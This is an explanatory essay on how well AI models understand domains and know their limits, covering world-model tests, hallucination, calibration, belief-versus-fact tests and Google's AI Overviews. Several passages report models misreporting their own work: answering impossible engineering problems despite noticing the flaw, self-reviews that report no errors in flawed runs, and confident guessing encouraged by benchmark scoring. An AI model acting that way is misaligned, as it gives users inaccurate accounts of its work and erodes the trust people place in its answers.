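The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, so a single detour probably invalidated most of the routes that had one.

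On an undisturbed ride, the model's own choices keep the taxi on routes like those in its training data. A model that has learned which turns usually follow which can then give the same directions as one that has the street map. After a detour, their directions can differ, because the taxi has reached its location by a route that hardly ever occurs in the training data. The map still applies there, but the learned sequences of turns don't cover it. This is a small distribution shift, since the streets stay the same and only the routes change. A weather model may face one when it has to forecast storms unlike those in its training data.

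A broad enough reliability test would include detours, but the coherence tests revealed the shortest-path model's weakness without anyone having to think of detours.

Three models are too few to show that the tests predict such failures in general, though the same team found the same pattern in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and one trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with other legal ones, only 5% of the championship model's games remained valid, compared with 97% of the other model's. In both domains, the model with the more expert training data did worse. Good drivers and good players avoid most of the possible routes and moves, so a model trained only to imitate them sees few examples of how to recover from a bad position.

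### Lost with a good map

The drawing of impossible streets was misleading. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the random-walk model and found a largely accurate map of Manhattan. Each intersection had its own pattern of internal activity. For 99.6% of intersections, these patterns revealed the taxi's position at least 90% of the time. The model's internal state also showed which intersection a given move would lead to, with 89% accuracy.

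They then checked whether the model used this map. Mid-ride, they swapped the pattern for the taxi's position with that of another intersection, one move from the destination. For 94% of the intersections tested, the model usually gave the correct turn for the new intersection.

So the model had a good map but sometimes got its position wrong. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns. On long rides that are still far from their destination, which are very rare in its training data, the signal for the current position weakens and the pattern for another intersection can take over. The model then chooses a turn that would be legal somewhere else. Beckmann and colleagues found that in all 146 pairs of routes they examined from the compression test, the model had the right position at the end of both routes. This included 94 pairs that failed the test, where the errors arose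 later in the ride. When they strengthened the correct position signal throughout the ride, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and success on a hard detour test rose from 63% to 72%.

The original conclusion holds for the shortest-path model. The same methods reliably identified only 13% of its intersections and recovered 24% of its street connections. The model does have a kind of compass that points towards the destination, which may be most of what it needs on a familiar ride.

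Either model would get passengers lost, but the remedies differ. A device that reported the taxi's position at every turn might help the random-walk model a lot, but the shortest-path model would still lack most of the map. The coherence tests can show that something is wrong, but finding out what required examining the model's interior.

More training also helps. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the random-walk data six times instead of once. Ordinary training then gave a compression score of 0.65, and 85% of routes remained valid when random turns replaced 75% of the model's choices. When they also trained the model to predict its own next internal state, these figures rose to 0.71 and 95%. Both versions scored 100% on legal next turns, so the usual test could not distinguish them.

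### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler worked out in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, and could predict their positions without knowing why. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. His law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that predicts orbits gets as far as Newton.

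Researchers trained a model with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further on a new task, estimating the force on a planet at each moment. For our own solar system, it received 1% of the true forces as examples, and its estimates of the rest were poor.

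In a larger experiment, the team used symbolic regression, which searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. They applied it to the model's force estimates for five different samples of solar systems and got five different laws. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which contains neither the distance nor the second mass. When they ran the same search on estimates from a simple statistical method with direct access to the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law all five times.

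A planet's positions alone do not determine the force on it, because its own mass has almost no effect on its orbit. But the researchers also supplied two correct force values for each test system. Only the distance varied within a system, so a model that used Newton's law could have worked out the remaining values from those two.

A result from Othello suggests why such failures matter in practice. The team gave several kinds of network new questions about the board, such as which colour had more pieces. The more closely a network's guesses from a few examples followed the true state of the board, the better it tended to learn the new tasks, though the correlation ranged from about 0.46 to 0.97 depending on the task. The team also found that a network could get the board wrong and still list exactly the right legal moves, because it had been trained only to predict the next move and had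 learned about as much of the board as it needed for that.

### Why the model missed Newton's law

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit model's failure to its design. The original team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary code, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. A model that can't tell how far apart two points are can't calculate a force that depends on distance.

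Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. Small errors then built up from step to step until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the predictions much more stable. With the noise, the new design was more accurate than the old one.

Even so, the model did not learn Newton's law when it could see 100 earlier positions. Its internal state encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the forces less well (about 0.9). It apparently fitted a curve to the past positions and extended it. When it could see only the last two positions, its internal state encoded the forces almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less clearly. Two positions are enough to apply Newton's law but too few to fit an ellipse.

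The version that fitted ellipses predicted orbits more accurately, because using 100 positions averages out the noise in each. An astronomer who only wants to know where a planet will be next month should therefore prefer it to the version that computes forces. Its ellipses were also a correct description of the orbits, though not the one the first team had tested for.

The force-based version should do better when a planet no longer follows its old ellipse. If a passing star pulled the planet off course, a curve fitted to the old positions would presumably continue the old orbit for some time. Liu and colleagues expect this advantage but call it speculation. The evidence for their repair is also narrower than the evidence for the original result. They used simplified orbits and looked for forces inside the model, while the original team tested whether its model could apply forces to a new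 task.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Models can also fail to apply what they state correctly. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explains that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then completes a poem in that scheme with a word that doesn't rhyme, and when asked, says that it doesn't.

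They argue that a few exam questions are enough to test a person because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question will expose the mistake. If models misunderstand things in other ways, a model can pass the same exam without grasping the concept.

The team tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When the models had to produce or edit an example of a concept they had defined correctly, about 40% of their answers were wrong. When they had to recognise examples of these concepts, their error score was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is as bad as tossing a coin, so roughly 28% of those answers were wrong.

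Some people who can define a concept would also fail to recognise it, particularly in the psychology questions, which used posts from an internet forum. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, and the rhyme example is convincing. But they give no human scores, and the 28% would be more informative if it could be compared with a figure for students.

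Models also judged their own examples in a separate conversation. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its examples in about 32% of cases. The rate was only about 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. But DeepSeek-R1 was wrong on 52% of the editing tasks, more often than GPT-4o, so a model can be consistent and still misuse a concept.

This kind of failure can make errors harder to catch. People usually take a clear definition as a sign that the speaker can apply it, so a student who has just read a correct explanation of the sunk cost fallacy sees less reason to check the example that follows.

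### Larger and newer models

The taxi and orbit models prove that near-perfect answers can come from a badly incomplete picture of the domain. But we can't tell from them how often this happens in the systems people use. They were small and trained only on directions or coordinates, whereas a large language model has been trained on street guides and physics textbooks and can write a program that searches a real map.

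Early evidence from general-purpose models points the same way as the evidence from small ones, but it is weak. In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues also gave GPT-4 puzzles about three people in three seats. It solved all of them, but when two sets of clues left exactly the same seatings possible, it judged further clues consistently in only 21% of cases. In the orbit study, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received the positions of a planet and ten force values, and had to fill in hundreds more. Most of the results were poor, but the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so a model might have done badly even if it knew Newton's law.

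*Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) asked models about videos of moving objects and added simpler questions about what they had perceived. Models that answered all the simpler questions correctly were hardly more likely to get the main question right, so models often seem to have reached their answers some other way. Models can similarly answer medical questions about an image without seeing it.

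Newer models fail less often. According to *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), they score close to the maximum on the leading physics benchmarks, and faulty grading accounted for part of the shortfall. Some of their remaining errors come from using a correct principle where it doesn't apply. In all four attempts at a problem about a projectile that explodes in flight, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly applied a rule about the centre of mass to the places where the fragments land.

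*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes a failure similar to the rhyme example. The models had to calculate quantities that can't exist, such as the forces left in a beam after a load that would have made it collapse. Some models noticed the flaw and reported a solution anyway. In both main comparisons, the newer model rejected more of the impossible problems than the older one for all five types of structure.

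A model can also have a map but fail to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether models could pick up a hidden layout from the prompt and then use it for a new task. The leading reasoning models did better than most open ones, particularly when the layout was a simple line, but did not fully solve the task.

Rules with exceptions are a more everyday test. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), the leading models got all 43 scenarios for one set of rules right and failed only one or two of 20 deliberately difficult ones. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 declared a 59-year-old veteran ineligible in every run, although the rules provided a route for him. Several results also changed when the researchers repeated the tests six weeks later, so a user who has checked a model carefully may have to check it again after an update.

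The closest equivalent of a detour for current models is a test in Zhang (2026), *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received everyday descriptions of worlds with different physics. They had to work out the rules, state them precisely and predict what would happen in new situations. In one world, force depended on speed instead of acceleration. Another followed Aristotle's mechanics, and a third had invented laws in four areas of physics. The models passed 6 of 15 runs in each of the first two worlds and none of 15 in the third.

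These are small numbers, and a run counted as a pass only if every required stage was correct. The errors in the third world are more informative than the score. The models had grasped part of the new world, since they almost always predicted correctly whether a quantity would rise or fall, but they often got the amount wrong because they had reverted to the formulas of real physics. When Zhang had each model review its own work, it reported no errors in at least two-thirds of the runs that contained one.

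## Tests of whether a model can tell what it does not know

People can cope with a source that makes mistakes if it stays silent, or at least hesitates, when it doesn't know the answer. To test whether a language model does this, researchers first have to decide what counts as knowing. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took five definitions of knowledge from philosophers, proposed ways to test models against them, and asked 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, what they thought of each.

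### One platypus, several verdicts

Under many earlier tests, a model counted as knowing a fact if it correctly completed one sentence, such as "The capital of Germany is". But a model that answers "Berlin" there may answer "Hamburg" when the sentence is worded differently. Philosophers' definitions of knowledge require more than a single correct completion, but differ on what else is needed. Fierro and colleagues illustrated this by asking a small version of Llama 3 about the statement that platypuses are mammals.

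| Definition | What it requires besides truth | Llama 3 on platypuses |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | The model also believes whatever follows from the statement, and nothing that contradicts it | Fails |
| Justified true belief | The model is confident and there is a sound rationale for the belief | Passes |
| Knowledge as a basic state | The statement is in the model's store of knowledge | Not tested |
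| Intellectual virtue | The model reached the belief only by aiming at the truth | Not tested |
| Successful prediction | The belief leads to mostly correct predictions on relevant matters | Passes |

The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs. It also answered that mammals do not lay eggs, which would mean that platypuses aren't mammals. So it fails under the strict version of true belief. It passes under justified true belief, because it could explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals, and under successful prediction, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right about nearly all mammals.

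Most people don't meet the strict definition. Plenty of people who know what a platypus is would say, if asked quickly, that mammals don't lay eggs. Still, the contradiction is useful because it shows which question the model will get wrong. The coherence tests on taxi routes work similarly. The model's pass on justification is less reassuring because it rests on an explanation the model wrote itself, and Chacón Sartori's experiments showed that such explanations can be far from what produced a success.

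In the survey, 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreed with the definition based on intellectual virtue, making it the most popular definition among philosophers. It is also one of the hardest to test, because there is no established way to show that a model was aiming at the truth. Philosophers mostly rejected the definition based on successful prediction, which is closest to how engineers evaluate models, although Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in their question put some people off. Among philosophers, 11% said that language models know things now and 24% said that they could in theory. The figures for computer scientists were 34% and 55%.

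All five definitions of knowledge are attempts to separate knowing from guessing. Someone choosing a source can therefore ask how often a model guesses without waiting for philosophers to agree on a definition.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers trace such hallucinations (invented statements that a model presents as fact) to two stages of training.

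In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Any model that generates statements can also be used to classify them, by accepting those to which it gives a high probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions,

error rate when generating ≳ 2 × error rate when classifying

A model can learn to spell because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can do little better than chance at classifying a date as right or wrong. If its error rate in classifying such dates is near 1/2, its error rate in generating them is near 1. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

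This doesn't make false answers inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Later training could teach it to, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they looked at mark answers simply as right or wrong, so "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, so developers who want a high score have a reason to let it guess.

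Their remedy is to deduct points for errors and to tell the model in advance how many. The tester picks a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. When both sides are expanded, the −pt terms cancel and leave p > t, so the model gains by answering only if its confidence exceeds the threshold.

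With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) At 60% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. Under right-or-wrong marking, t is 0, so the model should answer even at 1% confidence.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the same research, gives figures that show how much the marking scheme matters. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini got 24% right, got 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The table shows the points each model would earn per 100 questions under three penalties.

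| | No penalty | 1 point per error | 3 points per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The older model is ahead on accuracy alone, but the newer one scores higher if each error loses more than about 0.04 points, so almost anyone who minds being misled should prefer it. With a penalty of a full point, both models score below zero, worse than a program that declined every question. Neither model was given these penalties, though, and either might have abstained more often if it had been.

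The rule also depends on the model's confidence being accurate. A model that is fully confident in every answer will answer every question, whatever the penalty. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally bad and leaves out other ways of showing doubt, such as asking the user what a question means.

### The more accurate model can be the riskier one

Some influential tests now penalise guessing. *AA-Omniscience*, from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, aims to reward accuracy and punish bad guesses. A language model generated its 6,000 factual questions, which cover six fields, from academic and industry sources. The main score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer lowers it by as much as a right answer raises it, so a model that gives equal numbers of each gets 0. This corresponds to a confidence threshold, t, of 0.5 in Kalai's terms.

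When the test came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 13. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the top score, 44.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined to answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November 2026 rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% and its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, 11%, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026).

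The 59% does not mean that 59% of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are false. The share that is false also depends on the model's accuracy, and only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate on this test. An example with two models shows how the rate and accuracy combine. Their accuracies are invented, but their rates are the highest and lowest of these four.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 50% |
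| Hallucination rate | 59% | 4% |
| Wrong answers (rate × share not correct) | 23.6% | 2% |
| Questions declined | 16.4% | 48% |
| Share of the given answers that are wrong | 28% | 4% |

Model A gives 10 more correct answers per 100 questions than model B, but also 21.6 more wrong ones. It is the better choice only if a correct answer does more than twice as much good as an error does harm, which may be true in a pub quiz but hardly on a hospital ward. Staff there would have to catch about 92% of model A's errors to let through as few as they would by using model B with no checking.

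The staff would also have to work harder to catch model A's wrong answers. Nothing marks which 28% of its answers are wrong, so a careful nurse would have to check all 84. With model B, the staff know which 48 questions they need to look up elsewhere. But busy people may give up on a source that declines half of all questions and go back to the one that always answers.

A low hallucination rate doesn't prove self-knowledge either, since a model that refused every question would score 0%. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed in September 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. This very small model presumably declines nearly everything it can't answer, and perhaps much that it could. OpenAI points out that it can be easier for a small model to know its limits. A model that has learned no Māori can decline any question in it, while one that has learned a little must judge whether it has learned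 enough to answer.

The incentives have shifted somewhat since Kalai and colleagues wrote. AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong answers, is one of nine tests in Artificial Analysis' widely quoted Intelligence Index, and the firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's rise in the ranking partly to fewer hallucinations. But one such test among nine evidently doesn't stop a model that often guesses from ranking high. Fourteen months after OpenAI published its advice against rewarding guesses, its newest model ranked second on the index, even though it still guessed on more than half of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

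### Errors that go away when the question is rephrased

Counting wrong answers doesn't show whether the model lacked the fact or failed to retrieve it. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, suggest rephrasing the question to find out. They call the error a confabulation if the model gets every version wrong, and a semantic illusion if some rephrasing that adds no hints produces the right answer. The second term comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark answer "two" even though they know it was Noah.

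About ten rephrasings were enough to sort most errors consistently into semantic illusions and confabulations. The distinction is useful because the methods Kim and colleagues tried for reducing hallucinations worked far better on semantic illusions. Correcting a confabulation usually requires outside information, such as a document the model can search.

They describe the facts behind semantic illusions as accessible to the model, which overstates how easily it can retrieve them. For a typical question of this kind, only about 17% of the rephrasings led one of their two main models to the right answer, and about 13% did so for the other. We would not say that someone who gave the right directions to Larissa one time in six knew the way. At best, such a model has stored information that a better method could retrieve, but a user who asks once will usually get the wrong answer.

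Kim and colleagues also found that methods for detecting hallucinations flagged confident errors less often than answers in which the model expressed doubt, so they mostly flag answers whose wording already warns the reader. Confabulations were the hardest to detect, and the signals that worked best for them came from inside the model rather than from its wording.

### Saying "I know" and knowing

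Psychologists use the term "feeling of knowing" for a person's sense, before answering a question, that they could answer it. To look for something comparable in language models, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked several models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, asked whether they knew the answers. Measuring how often a model's claims to know match whether its answers are correct can be misleading, because a model that gets 93% of questions right can reach 93% agreement by always claiming to know, without any insight into which 7% it will get wrong.

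They therefore used a measure from signal detection theory, which was developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model claims to know when its answer is right, and the false alarm rate is how often it claims to know when its answer is wrong. The function z converts each rate to a position on the normal curve. A model that claims to know equally often in both cases scores 0, a score around 1 is moderate, and 2.5 is close to perfect. The two middle columns of the table are calculated from the rates that Park and colleagues report.

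| | Correct answers | Claims to know when right | Claims to know when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest simple agreement of the three models, at 91%, and the lowest d′. It claimed to know the answer to 88% of the questions it went on to get wrong, so its claims were almost useless as a warning. All three models would have reached higher agreement by claiming to know every answer. Their claims still carried some information, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's carried quite a lot, because it admitted ignorance on nearly half of the questions it got wrong. This contradicts Quattrociocchi and colleagues' unqualified statement that language models cannot monitor uncertainty.

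Training can improve this ability. Park and colleagues made many slightly altered copies of a model, scored each on correct answers and on correct claims about what it knew, and moved the model towards the copies that did best. They had to reward correct answers because a model could otherwise get full marks by answering everything wrongly and claiming to know nothing. The training raised the d′ of a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, from 0.29 to 1.02, higher than that of any of the three large models, though the small model still got only 51% of the questions right. The gains carried over to other sets of questions and other languages, so the model had not merely memorised which trivia questions were hard.

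A model can also become worse at judging what it knows as it learns more. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained seven open models on additional facts. All seven then answered more questions correctly, but six became worse at judging which ones they could answer. The measure was the probability that a model gives a higher self-rating to a question it gets right than to one it gets wrong, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while this probability fell from 0.74 to 0.52.

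So an update can make a model right more often but also remove the hesitation that preceded its mistakes. In the undetected error rate, e falls, but c also falls if users relied on the hesitation. Fu and colleagues repaired the damage by training the models' self-judgment after teaching them the new facts, and kept most of the gain in accuracy. People who use a chatbot at work therefore have reason to recheck, after each new version, how far they can trust its expressions of doubt, even when the developer reports better scores.

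### What the user believes

A good informant also keeps track of what the other person believes. In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models with KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and truth. In one kind of question, the user states a belief and then asks whether they hold it. For example, if a user writes that she believes goldfish forget everything within seconds and asks whether she believes this, the right answer is yes, even though the belief is false.

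GPT-4o correctly answered 98.2% of questions about what the user believed when the belief was true, but only 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The newer models in the study answered about 95% of questions correctly when a third person held the false belief, compared with 62.6% when the user did.

So the models can separate belief from truth, at least in some settings. One likely reason they fail with users is that developers train chatbots to correct misinformation, so a model that spots a false statement corrects it instead of answering the question. Most users would welcome the correction. But a doctor who wants a summary of what a patient believes about her illness needs the false beliefs recorded as beliefs, and a model that quietly corrects them makes the summary inaccurate. Stronger models have since replaced the ones Suzgun and colleagues tested, and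 they may do better.

### Advice without an answer key

All the measures so far require known right answers, but many people ask chatbots for advice on questions with no agreed answer, such as which of two job candidates to hire. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) propose judging a recommendation by how well it holds up when the question changes. They take the word "warrant" from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who used it for the quality that, in sufficient quantity, turns a true belief into knowledge. Their approach also draws on the idea that someone who knows something could not easily have been wrong about it.

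Suppose a manager asks whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students, and the model recommends the laptop. Vardi and Sedoc's procedure repeats the question ten times, then changes it in ways that shouldn't matter, such as reversing the order of the options or asking which is worse. If the model's preference changes in either step, the recommendation has no warrant. The procedure then asks about narrower cases, such as engineering students. If the recommendation changes in this step, it has conditional warrant, and the manager should find out which case applies. Finally, the procedure asks about broader or neighbouring cases, such as high-school students. A recommendation that changes only in this last step has basic warrant, and one that never changes has strong warrant.

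The test covered seven models and 100 everyday and professional questions. Even the most stable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave 25 unwarranted recommendations, and Llama 3.1 8B gave 81. In each of these cases, someone who asked only once would have seen a definite recommendation.

Stated confidence did not reliably predict whether a model would keep its answer. GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.3 70B both reported 100% confidence when asked whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets for a hall with 100 seats or 750 for a hall with 1,000. Yet both changed their recommendation when the question was repeated or reworded. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 45% confident in its choice between Spanish and Russian as the more useful language to learn, but it made the same choice every time.

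A model that changes its answer is not always making a mistake. If two options are about equally good, switching between them is useful information, but only to someone who asks more than once. Checking one recommendation this way takes about 30 further questions, which is practical for software but not for a person typing.

The harder problem is that a stable recommendation can be wrong. A model biased towards a heavily advertised brand could recommend it under every wording and in every context, and so be rated as having strong warrant. Vardi and Sedoc found that, for six of the seven models, people agreed with each other significantly more on questions where the model's recommendation had stronger warrant, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.59. But many people can share the same bias, and a model trained on their writing may share it too. On 40 further questions that experts had sorted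 into the four levels in advance, the ratings of six models matched the experts' in 30% to 60% of cases, compared with about 25% expected by chance. The method is therefore better at showing that advice lacks a firm basis than at showing that it has one.

### Calibration and what it leaves out

Calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy, gives people much of what Craig thought they look for in an informant. It also lets users apply Kalai's rule for themselves. If an error is nine times as bad for a nurse as a correct answer is good, the nurse can act on answers given with more than 90% confidence and look up the others.

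But a source can be calibrated without knowing much. A model that gets 60% of all questions right and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check, and its d′ would be 0. Kalai and colleagues note that a text predictor that gives every possible string the same probability is also calibrated, though it has learned nothing about the language.

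Calibrated probabilities don't prevent false statements either. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a model that predicts text well can be expected to produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it should spread the probability over all the dates. If it then has to write a date, that date is almost certainly wrong. To avoid this, the model has to use its uncertainty to decide whether to answer.

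Calibration is also an average over many questions, so it has the same weakness as an overall accuracy figure. If two-thirds of the questions are about common drugs and the rest are about new ones, a model that is right about 90% of the time on common drugs and 60% on new ones can pass the test by stating 80% confidence every time.

Even accurate confidence in a single case can fall short of knowledge. A model's confidence may reflect only how often questions of that type have familiar answers, just as the confidence of Hawthorne's ticket holder came only from the odds.

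Finally, a user can't tell from a percentage alone what to check. A pharmacist who is 80% sure about a dose can explain that her doubt concerns the patient's kidneys, and the nurse can then order a blood test. If the pharmacist gave only the figure, the nurse would know that something needed checking but not that it was the kidneys.

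## Google's AI Overviews: more correct answers, fewer supported by their sources

A link to a source gives users something more specific to check than a percentage does. Google has shown AI Overviews at the top of many search results since 2024. Its Gemini language models write these short answers after searching the web and usually link to the pages they cite. An answer is grounded if those pages support it. A reader who doubts a grounded answer can open a link and see the evidence.

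### Oumi's two rounds of tests

The New York Times asked Oumi, a start-up, to measure how accurate the Overviews were and how well their sources supported them. The Times published the results in April 2026, and the Miami Herald also ran the article, as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Oumi put 4,326 questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA test to Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026. Between the two rounds, Google upgraded the Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

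Oumi explains the method on its blog. Its software ran each search, took a screenshot of the Overview and collected the passages its links pointed to. GPT-5 judged whether the Overview had answered the question correctly. HallOumi++, Oumi's own model, judged whether the passages supported each claim. People checked a small sample of both models' verdicts, including HallOumi++'s verdicts on 25 accurate Overviews, and Oumi used the error rates they found to adjust its estimates.

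The last two rows of the table follow from the first two.

| | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Share of correct answers not fully supported | 37% | 56% |
| Correct and fully supported, as a share of all answers | 54% | 40% |
| Correct but not fully supported, as a share of all answers | 31% | 51% |

So out of every 100 answers, six more were correct, but 14 fewer were both correct and fully supported.

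Some of the wrong answers linked to pages that contained the correct information. Google said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. Of the three linked pages, a Facebook page gave no opening date, a travel blog was inexact, and Wikipedia gave both years. Another Overview said there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but it linked to the Hall of Fame's website, which lists him as a member.

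An Overview is "correct" if it gives the right answer to the question asked, but "fully supported" only if its sources back every claim, including asides. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an Overview that gave Dick Drago's correct age at death but the wrong date of death. A judge checking only the age would mark it correct.

Longer answers are also less likely to pass a measure that requires every claim to be supported. If each claim has a 90% chance of being supported by the sources, independently of the others, an Overview with five claims has a 59% chance of full support and one with eight has a 43% chance. Oumi doesn't say whether the Overviews grew longer between the rounds. If they did, that could explain part of the fall.

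### A right answer with the wrong evidence

A correct answer with an irrelevant link resembles a Gettier case, because the reader's belief is true but the page cited for it doesn't contain the answer. The parallel isn't exact, since Gettier's Smith had good evidence, while the reader only assumes that the page provides some. The answer may also not be lucky, because Gemini could have learned the fact reliably in training and then attached a poor link. But Google can give a right and a wrong answer to the same query seconds apart, so some readers get the right one by luck.

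Readers lose a way to check answers because missing support is no longer a useful warning. Suppose a reader distrusts every Overview whose sources don't fully support it. Even if all the wrong answers lacked support, the reader would have distrusted about 46 of every 100 Overviews in October, and only 15 of those (32%) would have been wrong. In February, the reader would have distrusted 60, of which only 9 (15%) would have been wrong. Google's small print tells readers to double-check responses, but a reader who did so in February would have had reason to doubt more than half of the correct ones.

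Mistakes also become harder to correct. Anyone can fix a wrong date on Wikipedia, and the next Overview may then be right, but if the error comes from Gemini's training, nobody outside Google can fix it at the source.

Overviews also make it less clear who is responsible for a claim. A newspaper article has a byline and an editor, but an Overview that draws on it without a usable link hides both. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reports one legal response. Liability gives an injured person someone to sue, but it doesn't help a reader trace a claim to its source.

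An answer can be supported by its source and still be wrong, though. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a championship he had made up. A day later, Google's AI Overview listed him first and cited the championship. But anyone who opened the link would have seen that Germain was praising himself on his own website.

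### Google's objections

A Google spokesperson said the study "has serious holes". In Ortiz's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, the company objects that Oumi used one AI to grade another, that SimpleQA is old and full of errors, and that its artificial questions don't reflect what people search for. It also says that its Gemini models lead the industry in accuracy and that Overviews meet the same quality standard as its other search features. Google told the New York Times that Overviews are more accurate than Gemini on its own, which gave incorrect information 28% of the time in Google's own test. The company said its protections against manipulation block the overwhelming majority of spam, and that most of the examples of manipulation involve searches people wouldn't actually do.

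Oumi replies that Google itself uses models as judges. Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, a version with fact-checked answers and about a quarter of the questions, but Oumi says Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by at most about 3%.

Google's objections cast more doubt on the 91% figure than on the change between the two rounds. Oumi used the same benchmark and the same kind of judging both times, so errors in either could explain why accuracy rose while support fell only if they affected Gemini 3's answers differently from the earlier ones. Errors in SimpleQA's answer key also have little effect on the support figures, because HallOumi++ compares claims with the linked passages, not the key.

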